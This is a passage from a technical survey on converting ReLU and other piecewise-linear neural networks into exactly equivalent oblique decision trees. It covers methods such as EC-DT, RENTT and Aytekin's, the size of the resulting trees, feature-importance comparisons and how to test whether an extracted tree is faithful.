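The tree has one level per hidden unit, and its tests follow the order of the layers. C4.5 instead starts with the test that best separates the classes.

Biases can be included by adding a first entry, always 1, to the input vector. Each unit's bias becomes its weight for that entry. The first row of every Wᵢ, except the one leading to the output, is (1, 0, …, 0), which copies the 1 to the next layer. Aᵢ always leaves this entry on. The first column of Dᵢ then contains the combined effect of all the biases so far.

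The same method works for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number such as 0.3 instead of replacing them with zero, so Aᵢ contains 0.3 where it would otherwise contain 0. Some functions also need an offset. For example, the "hard tanh" is −1 for sums below −1, equals the sum between −1 and 1, and is 1 above that, so its outer pieces are nonzero constants. Monke and colleagues put these constants in the first column of Aᵢ, where they multiply the extra input of 1. A hard-tanh unit needs a three-way split because its activation has three pieces.

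A network usually ends with a sigmoid or a softmax, which turns several scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Neither function is piecewise linear, but this does not matter if only the predicted class is needed. The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input is positive, so one more oblique split gives the class. The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the class is the one with the highest score. *Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that networks that choose among K treatments also have equivalent oblique trees. It allows K(K − 1)/2 extra levels for the choice, enough to compare every pair of treatments.

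### A network with three hidden units

Take a network with two inputs and these hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 0.5)

The first two units form the first layer and h₃ forms the second. The network predicts class 1 if h₃ is positive and class 0 otherwise.

With the extra 1, the input vector is (1, x₁, x₂). The rows of D₀ for h₁ and h₂ are (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1), so the first two tests are x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₂ − x₁ > 0. The row of W₁ for h₃ is (−0.5, 1, 1). If h₁ is on and h₂ is off, A₁ deletes h₂, and the row of D₁ for h₃ is

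−0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, −1) + 1 × (0, 0, 0) = (−0.5, 1, −1)

The third test on this branch is therefore x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 > 0. The same calculation for the other branches gives eight leaves:

| h₁ | h₂ | Sum of the third unit | h₃ | Inputs that reach the leaf | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | −0.5 | On | None | – |
| On | On | −0.5 | Off | None | – |
| On | Off | x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 | On | x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 | 1 |
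| On | Off | x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 | Off | 0 < x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5 | 0 |
| Off | On | x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 | On | x₂ − x₁ > 0.5 | 1 |
| Off | On | x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 | Off | 0 < x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.5 | 0 |
| Off | Off | −0.5 | On | None | – |
| Off | Off | −0.5 | Off | Only x₁ = x₂ | 0 |

No input reaches the first two leaves, because x₁ cannot be both larger and smaller than x₂. None reaches the seventh, because −0.5 is not positive. Only inputs on the line x₁ = x₂, which has no area, reach the last leaf. The other four leaves cover the rest of the plane.

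One can drop the test for h₂ from the tree. If h₁ is on, h₂ must be off. If h₁ is off, h₂ is on everywhere except on the line x₁ = x₂, and there the formula x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 also gives −0.5. This leaves:

- x₁ − x₂ > 0:
  - x₁ − x₂ > 0.5: class 1
  - x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5: class 0
- x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0:
  - x₂ − x₁ > 0.5: class 1
  - x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.5: class 0

For the input (0.9, 0.2), the network computes h₁ = 0.7, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 0.2, and predicts class 1. In the tree, the difference of 0.7 passes both tests, and the leaf's linear function gives 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2, the same value that the network computes.

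This is still not the smallest tree for the network. A tree that first tests whether x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 and then whether x₂ − x₁ > 0.5 needs only those two tests and three leaves. The conversion separates the two class 0 regions because different units are on in them, although the network gives the same output in both. A tree converted this way therefore describes how the network computes its output, sometimes in more detail than is needed to reproduce that output.

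### From linear regions to trees

The observation that these networks are piecewise linear predates the tree algorithms, and Monke and colleagues trace it through several earlier papers. In 2018, Chu and colleagues converted a piecewise-linear network into an equivalent set of linear classifiers, each valid in its own region, and identified the inputs that dominate each classifier. Balestriero and Baraniuk described networks as compositions of "max-affine spline operators". A max-affine function takes the largest of several linear functions. For example, a ReLU outputs the larger of 0 and the unit's sum. Both descriptions are exact, but neither arranges the regions as a sequence of yes/no questions.

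In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) connected ReLU networks with trees while working on a different problem, how to train oblique trees with the tools of deep learning. Within a linear region, a ReLU network's slope with respect to each input is constant, so a model built on these slopes has a constant output in each region, like a tree with a class at each leaf. They proved that such "locally constant networks" and decision trees can represent the same functions, and that M units can represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves.

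The tests in such a tree are interdependent. A full binary tree with ten levels has 1,023 tests, but if it comes from a network with ten hidden units, all the tests are combinations of those ten units' weights.

### EC-DT and Extended C-Net

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, turned the idea into an algorithm for networks that somebody has already trained. EC-DT ("Exact-Convertible Decision Tree") creates one level for each hidden unit and then writes a rule for each leaf. It goes through the layers in order and adds one inequality per unit. If a unit is off, it sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero before multiplying them into the next layer, which has the same effect as the zeros in Aᵢ. Finally, it deletes rules whose inequalities contradict each other. (The published pseudocode appears to have its two inequality signs the wrong way round, since it writes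 "> 0" for units that are off.)

Their own example is a network that computes whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network has four cases, one of which is impossible. The first two units of the example above would also solve this problem, because h₁ + h₂ is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they agree.

Extended C-Net is a compromise between this method and ordinary tree growing:

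1. Record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Use C5.0 to grow a tree that predicts the class from these activations.
3. Convert all the earlier hidden layers exactly, as EC-DT does.
4. Replace each of C5.0's tests on the last hidden layer with the corresponding weighted sum of the inputs.

In the last step, if C5.0 tests whether a ReLU unit's activation exceeds a threshold of zero or more, the result is the same as for the unit's sum, which the effective matrix expresses in terms of the inputs. Only the second step is approximate, whereas DeepRED approximates the connection between every pair of layers.

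Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods on 20 problems, using networks with two hidden layers of five units each. For 18 of the problems they trained 100 networks. The other two concerned a simulated sheepdog that collects sheep and drives them to a target, with ten networks for each task. C5.0, growing a tree directly from the inputs, served as a baseline. Some of the results were:

| Problem | C5.0 fidelity | Extended C-Net fidelity | EC-DT fidelity |
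|---|---|---|---|
| Points inside or outside a circle | 97.5% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Skin colour | 91.9% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Balance scale | 84.6% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Ionosphere | 95.9% | 93.3% | 100% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 84.9% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Sheepdog, collecting | 94.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Sheepdog, driving | 92.7% | 98.3% | 100% |

EC-DT reached 100% fidelity on all 20 problems. This mainly confirms that the program works, because the conversion is mathematically guaranteed to be exact. Monke and colleagues likewise found that their trees and networks agreed up to rounding error. The comparison between the other two methods is more informative. Extended C-Net had higher average fidelity than C5.0 on 15 of the 20 problems, although several of the differences were small. It also needed fewer rules on most problems because it can use oblique splits.

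### What an exact rule looks like

Exact conversion builds the tree from the network's weights alone, so it avoids the errors of trees fitted to training cases. The full tree matches the network even on inputs unlike any in the training data. A drawback is that each test in the tree can involve all the inputs.

*An Exact Transformation from Deep Neural Networks to Multi-Class Multivariate Decision Trees* (2020), the first version of Nguyen and colleagues' paper, prints a rule from each method for deciding whether a patch of an image shows human skin. The inputs are the amounts of blue (B), green (G) and red (R), from 0 to 255. The C5.0 rule has three tests:

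- B > 92
- G ≤ 157
- R > 231

The EC-DT rule has eleven tests, one for each of the ten hidden units and one for the output, and each test involves all three colours. The first is −0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > −5.23, and the last is 3.32B − 1.80G − 1.27R + 46.98 > 0. The rule contains 44 numbers, compared with three in the C5.0 rule. In a network for images, a single test could involve every pixel.

The effect of fixing the activation pattern is visible in this rule. All five units in the first layer are on, but only two of the five in the second are. Their tests are

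−0.32B + 0.50G − 0.10R > 11.20
−0.64B + 0.27G + 0.29R > 7.15

Apart from rounding, the weights in the rule's last test are the sum of about −1 times the weights in the first of these tests and −4.7 times those in the second. The other three second-layer units do not affect the output at this leaf. Their tests only define where the leaf's region ends.

The Extended C-Net rule has six tests. Five are the first-layer tests from the EC-DT rule. The sixth has the same weights as EC-DT's test for the last hidden unit, but it checks whether the weighted sum is above −5.37, while EC-DT checks whether it is at most −7.76. The unit switches on at −7.76, so its activation is 2.39 when the weighted sum is −5.37. C5.0 must therefore have tested whether the activation was above 2.39.

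An exact tree can also be written as a program of nested if-then-else statements. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) does this for networks that control an agent. It trains a ReLU network by reinforcement learning, then converts the network into an equivalent oblique tree.

### Aytekin's trees for simple functions

In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) presents the equivalence as a general fact about neural networks. Aytekin acknowledges that earlier papers had shown much of this for feedforward ReLU networks, and claims to extend their findings to recurrent networks and any activation function.

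The clearest example is a network that Aytekin trained to compute x² for values of x between −2.5 and 2.5. It has four hidden units with leaky ReLUs, so its tree has 16 nominal leaves. Many paths contain tests whose outcome is already certain, such as whether x is below 0.32 after the tree has established that it is below −1.16. Removing these leaves five regions:

| Region | Network's output |
|---|---|
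| x below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| x from −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| x from 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| x from 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

Neighbouring formulas agree where their regions meet, apart from rounding, as they must for a ReLU-type network. The table also shows that the network has not learned that x² is the same for x and −x, since the regions are not symmetrical around zero. Outside the training range, the two end pieces continue as straight lines, so at x = 5 the network outputs 14.5 instead of 25.

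This tree is readable because it has only one input, so every weighted sum reduces to a threshold on x. Aytekin's other example, which separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, has two inputs and oblique splits. Its tree contains regions that no training data fall into. A person could find such regions in a drawing of the plane, but not as easily in a problem with fifty inputs.

### Skip connections, convolution and recurrence

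Exact conversion also covers several other kinds of network, including those with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If both are linear functions of the network's inputs, their sum is too, so the skip connection only adds a term to the effective matrix.

Normalisation layers rescale activations during training. Batch normalisation uses fixed constants after training, so it is linear and can merge with a neighbouring layer. Aytekin writes that this is true of the popular normalisation layers, but layer normalisation is not linear, because it divides by the standard deviation of the current case's own activations.

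Convolutional networks, the standard type for images before transformers, slide a small filter over the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. Monke and colleagues rewrite this as an ordinary matrix in which the filter's weights repeat. Suppose an image is three pixels wide and two high, and a filter has the weights a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row. The filter fits in two positions. With the pixels listed row by row, the matrix is

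a b 0 c d 0
0 a b 0 c d

The rest of the derivation stays the same. The tree needs a separate level for each position of each filter, because the same filter can be on in one part of the image and off in another.

Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small area. It has no weights, but a decision tree can still find the largest value by comparing pairs. Each comparison tests the difference between two weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum. Monke and colleagues compare every pair, which takes six tests for an area of two by two pixels. If the values are 1, 2, −1 and −4, the tests identify the second as the largest, and the matrix for the next layer copies that value and deletes the others.

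A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step, feeding its activations from each step into the next. One can unroll it into a feedforward network with a copy of the recurrent layer for each step. Each unit then needs one test per step, so a layer of ten units adds 200 levels to the tree for a 20-step sequence. The conversion works only for simple recurrent units with piecewise-linear activations. It fails for LSTM units because they multiply activations by each other, and the product of two linear functions is generally not linear.

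Monke and colleagues say that earlier work left gaps concerning biases and activation offsets. The criticism about offsets is fair, because Aytekin treats the activation function as multiplication by a slope, which fails for functions like the hard tanh. At an input of 3, the hard tanh has a slope of 0, so multiplying by the slope gives 0 instead of the correct value of 1. The criticism about biases is less convincing, because EC-DT calculates them explicitly and Aytekin notes that they can be included by adding a constant input of 1. Monke and colleagues' software, RENTT, so far converts only fully connected networks, although their proofs also cover convolution, max pooling and recurrence.

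### Does it work for any activation function?

Aytekin claims in the abstract that "any neural network with any activation function" is exactly equivalent to a decision tree. However, the paper treats smooth functions such as tanh as piecewise-linear functions with infinitely many pieces, so even a single unit with such an activation needs infinitely many branches. Aytekin concedes that this "might not be a useful result".

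The tanh function is not linear over any interval, so each of its "pieces" is a single point. An infinite tree can have a leaf for every possible input, and such a tree can represent any function, so we would learn nothing about neural networks from the equivalence.

The claim is false for finite trees. Suppose a network has two sigmoid units, s(x₁) and s(x₂), and predicts class 1 if their sum exceeds 1.5. As x₁ grows, the boundary value of x₂ falls towards 0 without reaching it, so the boundary is a curve. A finite tree with oblique splits has boundaries made of finitely many straight pieces, so it misclassifies some inputs.

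Aytekin and Monke et al. both suggest replacing the smooth function with a piecewise-linear approximation. For tanh, 25 equal segments between −4 and 4, with a constant on either side, are enough to keep the error within 0.01. With these 27 pieces per unit, a network of ten hidden units has 27¹⁰ nominal leaves, about 200 trillion, compared with 1,024 for ten ReLU units. The tree is exact only for the approximate network. It can disagree with the original near the class boundaries, and small errors in one layer affect the sums in the next.

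### Softmax attention in language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use attention to combine information from different parts of a text. The model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers. From this list it calculates a query, a key and a value, each a set of weighted sums. To update a token, attention multiplies the token's query by the key of each token it can draw on to get a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which attention uses to take a weighted average of the values.

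This is not piecewise linear. Suppose there are two tokens, each represented by a single number, x₁ and x₂, and each number also serves as the token's query, key and value. The first token's new value is then

(e^(x₁²) x₁ + e^(x₁x₂) x₂) / (e^(x₁²) + e^(x₁x₂))

With x₁ fixed at 1, the result is 0.73 for x₂ = 0, 1 for x₂ = 1 and 1.73 for x₂ = 2. The two steps differ in size, and the result follows a smooth curve between these points. Methods based on linear regions therefore do not apply directly to softmax attention, as *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) notes. A softmax at the end of a network does not prevent exact conversion, because the predicted class depends only on the order of the scores. The softmax in attention cannot be ignored in this way, because later layers use the exact numbers that attention produces.

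Replacing the softmax with a ReLU does not make attention piecewise linear. *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (2024) shows that attention is then piecewise cubic, because it multiplies a query, a key and a value. In the example, the first token's new value becomes x₁³ + x₁x₂² when x₁ and x₂ are both positive. Stacking layers can raise the degree further.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) studies both softmax attention and "hardmax" attention, which selects the token with the highest score instead of averaging. The output of hardmax attention is that token's value, which is a weighted sum. But the scores are products of queries and keys, so the boundaries between the regions where different tokens are selected are generally curved. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* proves that if the keys are fixed, the regions form a power diagram, a division of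 space into cells with flat sides.

The exact result therefore does not cover softmax attention. If a transformer's feedforward layers use ReLUs, one can convert each layer into an exact tree, but that tree tests the activations that enter the layer rather than the words of the text. Many language models also use smooth activation functions in these layers, which rules out an exact conversion.

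## How large exact trees become and what can be read from them

Exact conversion gives the tree one level per hidden unit, and each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with n hidden units can need up to 2ⁿ leaves. That is 4,096 for 12 units and about 8 × 10²⁸ for 96. Aytekin points out that a first layer of 64 units already gives the full tree at least 2⁶⁴ branches, which makes it intractable. Most of these branches are usually empty, and a program can avoid building them, but the remaining tree may still be too complicated to read.

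### Why most activation patterns never occur

Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a straight boundary. With one input, the boundary is a point, and 12 points divide a line into at most 13 intervals. Only 13 of the 4,096 patterns can then occur. With two inputs, the boundary is a line, and 12 lines divide the plane into at most 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 regions. In general, a layer of n units with d inputs has at most

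C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

activation patterns, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n.

The second layer's units then divide each of these regions with more straight cuts. The limit for both layers together is the product of the limits for each.

Nguyen and colleagues converted networks of three sizes that classify points as inside or outside a circle. The problem has two inputs, and they trained 100 networks of each size:

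| Units in the two hidden layers | Combinations of on and off | Geometric limit | Average leaves in the pruned exact tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 64 | 49 | 6.4 |
| 4 and 4 | 256 | 121 | 9.7 |
| 5 and 5 | 1,024 | 256 | 13.4 |

The number of combinations grows 16-fold, but the number of leaves only doubles. Nearly every remaining path still tests all the hidden units and the output, so pruning mostly removed whole branches instead of merging occupied ones.

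Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014 that the largest possible number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. For example, the folding network from the discussion of oblique trees uses 20 units in ten layers to divide the range of a single input into 1,024 linear pieces, whereas 20 units in one layer can produce at most 21.

Ordinary networks seem to stay far below this maximum. Hanin and Rolnick found in 2019 that the average number of activation patterns in a network with random initial weights is at most roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. In their experiments, the number stayed on this scale during training.

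Neither limit helps much when there are many inputs. If 54 inputs can vary freely, a first layer of 64 units can produce almost all of its 2⁶⁴ patterns, and 96⁵⁴ is far larger than 2⁹⁶. For such a network, the practical limit is the amount of data, because N examples can produce at most N different patterns.

### Building only the branches that examples reach

RENTT, the software by Monke and colleagues, uses this limit. Its name stands for "Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation", and it works as follows:

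1. Run the examples through the network and record which activation patterns occur in the first hidden layer.
2. Create branches for these patterns only, and calculate the effective matrix for each.
3. Extend the patterns to the next layer, again keeping only the combinations that occur.
4. Continue to the last hidden layer. At each node, store the pattern so far, the effective matrix and the examples that reach it.

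Take the earlier network with three hidden units, which predicts class 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 0.5. Suppose the only examples are (0.9, 0.2), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9). They produce three patterns, so RENTT builds three of the eight possible leaves:

| Example | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | On | Off | On | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | On | Off | Off | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | Off | On | On | 1 |

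A new input, (0.4, 0.5), turns h₁ off, h₂ on and h₃ off, and the tree has no branch for this pattern. A program that followed the only branch available at the last test would predict class 1, although the network predicts class 0.

Unlike the full tree, RENTT's tree therefore matches the network only for inputs, including new ones, whose activation patterns already have a branch. It gives no output for other patterns. RENTT could add a missing branch when needed, but this requires keeping the original network to calculate the new matrix. Aytekin suggests treating inputs with unseen patterns as invalid where the application permits. This might suit a system that should refuse unfamiliar cases, but an input with an unseen pattern is not necessarily unusual.

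A third option is to remove only the patterns that no input can produce. The tree then stays exact everywhere, but Monke and colleagues expect this removal to take much more time and memory.

The agreement they found between their trees and networks does not test this limit, because they built the trees from the patterns in both the training and test data, which ensured that every test example had a branch. It remains open how often a tree built from the training data alone would fail on new cases.

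### How large the trees were

Monke and colleagues converted nine networks. The first two learned simple functions, |x| and 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, and the others learned from standard data sets:

| Problem | Examples in the data set | Units in the two hidden layers | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | – | 8 and 4 | 39 |
| Linear function | – | 8 and 4 | 48 |
| Diabetes progression | 442 | 8 and 4 | 201 |
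| California house prices | 20,640 | 8 and 4 | 159 |
| Iris species | 150 | 8 and 4 | 114 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 768 | 8 and 4 | 169 |
| Wine quality | 178 | 8 and 4 | 68 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 8 and 4 | 398 |
| Forest cover type | 581,012 | 64 and 32 | 7,638,684 |

A full tree for 12 units has 8,191 nodes, so the first eight trees are much smaller than they could have been. More data does not always produce a larger tree, since the tree for house prices is smaller than the tree for diabetes progression even though its dataset has almost 50 times as many examples.

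Much of an exact tree can be unnecessary. A linear function needs only one leaf with a formula, but the tree for the linear function has 48 nodes because it separates inputs that turn different units on.

The Forest Cover Type network predicts which of seven kinds of forest grows on a plot of land, from 54 inputs such as elevation and soil type. Its tree has about 13 nodes for each of the 581,012 examples in the data set. At least one example reaches each leaf, so the tree has at most 581,012 leaves and fewer than that many nodes with two branches. At least about 85% of the nodes therefore have only one branch, because all the examples that reach them get the same result on the test. The number of nodes never decreases from one level to the next, so the tree must also have at least about 79,000 leaves. On average, then, at most about seven examples reach each leaf, which makes the tree more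 like an index of the data than a summary of what the network learned.

### Running time and memory

Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with EC-DT on the iris, diabetes diagnosis and car data, using networks of increasing size. They fitted curves of the form a × xᵇ to the results for the larger networks, where x is the number of hidden units, and extended the curves to 10,000 units:

| | RENTT | EC-DT | Basis |
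|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of running time | x^1.3 to x^1.5 | x^18.9 to x^19.0 | Fitted to measurements |
| Growth of memory use | x^1.7 to x^1.9 | x^8.6 to x^8.7 | Fitted to measurements |
| Time for 10,000 units | 3 to 30 minutes | More than 10⁴⁹ years | Extrapolated |
| Memory for 10,000 units | 31 to 630 GB | 2 to 4 × 10²³ GB | Extrapolated |

The computer had 96 GB of memory, so most of the figures in the last row are far beyond what it could have held.

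The extrapolation for EC-DT is much too low because it uses a power law, while EC-DT's work grows exponentially. EC-DT builds the full tree before pruning, and each additional unit doubles the number of leaves. Going from 10,000 to 10,001 units would therefore roughly double the work, but a curve proportional to x¹⁹ rises by only 0.2%. The fitted exponent describes the range that Monke and colleagues measured and is of little use for predicting the work on larger networks. The error hardly matters in practice, since EC-DT is impossible to run at 10,000 units under either estimate.

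RENTT's figures need more caution because someone might rely on them. They come from data sets with at most 1,728 examples, which limits the tree to 1,728 leaves however many units the network has. Forest Cover Type has over 300 times as many examples, and its tree reached 7.6 million nodes for a network with only 96 units. A network with 10,000 units would normally also have a large data set, and the fitted curves do not cover simultaneous growth in network and data set size.

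Once built, a small tree can run faster than the network. For his x² network, Aytekin counts an average of 2.6 comparisons and 2 multiplications or additions per input in the tree, compared with 4 and 16 in the network. The tree applies its weights directly to the inputs and calculates only the tests on one path. However, it needs more storage. His tree for the two crescent-shaped groups of points stores 39 numbers, compared with 15 for the network, and the difference grows quickly in larger networks.

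### Does an equivalent tree make the network interpretable?

An earlier abstract of Aytekin's paper reportedly called neural networks "interpretable by design". The revised abstract claims only that the equivalence improves our understanding of networks and "paves the way to tackle their black-box nature". In the revised paper, Aytekin uses "interpretable by design" only for models such as decision trees.

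The stronger claim does not follow from the equivalence. People can read a decision tree if it is small and its tests are simple, and exact conversion guarantees neither. The networks that Nguyen and colleagues trained to recognise skin colour have three inputs, ten hidden units, and 56 weights and biases in total. The exact trees average 28.9 leaves. If each leaf takes 44 numbers, as in the EC-DT rule for skin shown earlier, an average tree contains about 1,270 numbers, more than 20 times as many as the network.

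Nguyen and colleagues also grew C5.0 trees from the networks' answers. The following averages are for networks with two hidden layers of five units:

| Problem | C5.0: leaves, tests per leaf | C5.0: accuracy | Exact tree: leaves, tests per leaf | Exact tree: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 2.5, 1.2 | 98.9% | 13.5, 11.0 | 98.9% |
| Skin colour | 48.3, 2.6 | 86.8% | 28.9, 11.0 | 94.4% |
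| Balance scale | 19.0, 2.9 | 78.0% | 20.4, 10.0 | 95.1% |
| Satellite images | 70.8, 5.0 | 85.1% | 80.9, 9.0 | 89.2% |

For room occupancy, the exact tree is a poor choice because a C5.0 tree with two or three leaves is just as accurate and much easier to read. For the balance scale, the simpler tests lower accuracy by 17 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend C5.0 when there are few inputs and straight boundaries separate the classes well. They concede that the exact rules are less interpretable than C5.0's.

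As one remedy, they propose drawing the rules instead of printing them. For skin colour, they fix red at 255 and plot green against blue. The C5.0 rule then appears as a rectangle on a colour map and the exact rule as a polygon, so a reader can see which shades each rule covers. This works because fixing one of three inputs leaves two to plot. With 54 inputs, a reader would have to fix 52, and each choice would give a different picture.

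Monke and colleagues write that their trees have the same inner logic as the networks but are too complex to understand without further simplification. They still think the trees are useful as a record of how many examples reach each region. A developer could use these counts, without reading the tests, to find regions with few examples, where the network's behaviour depends on little evidence, and collect more data there.

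### Reducing a tree to feature importance

To get explanations that people can use, Monke and colleagues reduce each leaf to one number per input. Within a linear region, the effective matrix gives the network's output as a weighted sum of the inputs. They call an input's weight its *effect*, and the weight multiplied by the input's value its *contribution*.

In the network with three hidden units, the input (0.9, 0.2) falls in the region where the output is x₁ − x₂ − 0.5:

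| | Effect | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| x₂ | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Constant | – | – | −0.5 |
| Output | | | 0.2 |

The contributions add up exactly to the output. For the input (0.2, 0.9), the formula is x₂ − x₁ − 0.5, so the effects of x₁ and x₂ both change sign. A single effect of x₁ for the whole network would be misleading, because the average of 1 and −1 is 0, although x₁ affects the output.

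For a whole region, RENTT averages the absolute values of the contributions and reports the overall direction separately. For the whole network, it averages the regions, giving each the same weight regardless of how many examples it contains, so rare regions can dominate the result. If 999 examples lie in a region where an input contributes 0.1 and one lies in a region where it contributes 5, RENTT's average is 2.55, while the average over the examples is about 0.105.

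Finding the effect of an input in a single case does not require the tree. The effect is the slope of the network's output with respect to that input, and backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, can calculate it directly from the network. Aytekin mentions earlier work that used such slopes to highlight the important parts of images, and says the resulting maps are often noisy.

### The comparison with LIME and SHAP

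Monke and colleagues call their values the "ground truth" and use them to judge other methods. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for inputs near a single case. SHAP starts from the average prediction and measures how the prediction changes as it reveals a case's input values, averaging the changes over different orders. BreakDown also starts from the average prediction but fixes the inputs one after another.

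They measured the disagreement between two methods as the typical difference between their values, divided by the average size of those values. RENTT differed from the other three by 153% to 549% on regression problems and by about 1,700% to 10,400% on classification problems. They conclude that the common methods fail to reproduce known explanations.

For the absolute-value function at x = 0.75, the output is 0.75. RENTT attributes all of it to x, with a constant of 0. SHAP starts from the average prediction, 0.5, and attributes the remaining 0.25 to x. Both explanations add up to the correct output, but RENTT compares the case with an input of zero, while SHAP compares it with the average. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that these different starting points cause most of the disagreement here, and that SHAP and BreakDown agree with the expected result after correcting for them. They did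 not correct for them in the comparison because they consider the starting point part of each method.

A difference in scale probably explains much of the disagreement on classification problems. RENTT explains the network's scores before the softmax or sigmoid is applied, and these scores can be any size. For example, its average contribution for elevation in the forest data is 183.7. The other methods apparently explain the probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, so their values are much smaller.

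The comparison of global methods has a similar problem. For the function 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, the Shapley Effects method gave x₁ an importance of 0.057 and x₂ an importance of 0.0034, a ratio of about 17 to 1. Monke and colleagues object that x₁ receives a disproportionate share, since its weight is only four times that of x₂. But Shapley Effects divide up the variance of the output, and an input's contribution to that variance grows with the square of its weight. If the inputs vary equally, the correct ratio is 16 to 1, which is close to the method's result.

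On the car data, the RENTT and Shapley Effects rankings of the inputs differ considerably but are not unrelated. Ranking the published values by magnitude gives an agreement of about 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The much lower agreement of 0.005 comes from ranking the same values with their signs, which puts safety last in RENTT's list because its value is −3.47, although only two inputs have values of larger magnitude.

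Monke and colleagues warn that "importance" has several meanings and that a comparison may favour whichever meaning one prefers. Their values are exact for effect and contribution as they define them. A physician who asks how a patient differs from the average patient is asking a different question, and SHAP's starting point is closer to it.

They also ran each method on both the network and its equivalent tree, which should give the same results. BreakDown's results differed by over 200% on the iris, wine and car data but by less than 0.001% on diabetes diagnosis. They take such differences as evidence that the methods depend on how a model is implemented. However, BreakDown uses only a model's outputs, so it cannot distinguish two models with identical outputs. The large differences occurred on the problems with more than two classes, and diabetes diagnosis has only two, so a more likely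 cause is that the software passed the outputs for several classes to BreakDown in different forms for the network and the tree.

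## Checking whether an extracted tree is faithful and readable

Extraction methods are meant to produce trees that match the network and that people can read. As evidence, researchers usually report fidelity on test examples for the match and the number of nodes or terms for readability. But test fidelity only measures the match on inputs like those in the test set, and the few experiments with human readers have mostly used small trees.

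### The same answers from different features

A tree can agree with the network on every test example and still use different features. In the *NeuroRule* data, people had a commission exactly when they earned less than 75,000. Suppose a network answers "Group A" whenever a person has no commission, while the extracted tree tests whether the salary is at least 75,000:

| Salary | Commission | Network | Tree | Occurs in the data |
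|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | Yes | B | B | Yes |
| 90,000 | No | A | A | Yes |
| 90,000 | Yes | B | A | No |
| 60,000 | No | A | B | No |

Fidelity is 100% on any test set drawn from these data, however large. But if the employer starts paying commission to high earners, the tree will differ from the network on every one of them.

The tree is also misleading about people already in the data. Someone who earns 90,000 and asks what would change the network's answer would conclude from the tree that a lower salary would, when in fact only a commission would. Artificial inputs like TREPAN's would include the last two rows and reveal the difference, so they can be useful for testing a tree even if they were not used to grow it.

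### How much a test set guarantees

For inputs drawn in the same way as the test set, the guarantee is easy to calculate. If the tree and the network disagree on a share p of all such inputs, the probability of seeing no disagreement in n independent test cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 cases without a disagreement, one can therefore be 95% confident that p is at most 0.3%. The binomial distribution gives a similar limit when there are some disagreements:

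| Test cases | Limit on p if none disagree | Limit on p if 5% disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.4% |

These limits do not depend on the tree's size or the network's depth. But many test sets in this literature are small. Even perfect agreement on the 438 test cases in DeepRED's letter experiment would not rule out a true disagreement rate of 0.7%.

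The limits also assume that nobody used the test cases to choose the tree, but ECLAIRE's settings were chosen that way. To be 95% confident about the best of 14 trees, one can divide the allowed 5% chance of error by 14, which raises the limit for a tree with no disagreements from about 3/n to 5.6/n.

Finally, p is an average over all inputs, so a rate of 0.3% might mean that the errors are scattered or that the tree is wrong about every patient with a condition that affects 0.3% of patients.

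### Proving a rule with validity intervals

A proof can cover inputs that no test set contains. Thrun developed validity interval analysis for this purpose between 1993 and 1995. To prove a rule such as "if the inputs lie within these ranges, then class C", the method assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction:

1. Give every unit an interval of possible activations. The inputs get the rule's ranges, the output gets the range that would mean "not C", and the hidden units get 0 to 1.
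2. Working forwards, calculate the lowest and highest sum each unit can receive from the layer before, and narrow its interval to match.
3. Working backwards, narrow the intervals in each layer to values that are compatible with the layer after.
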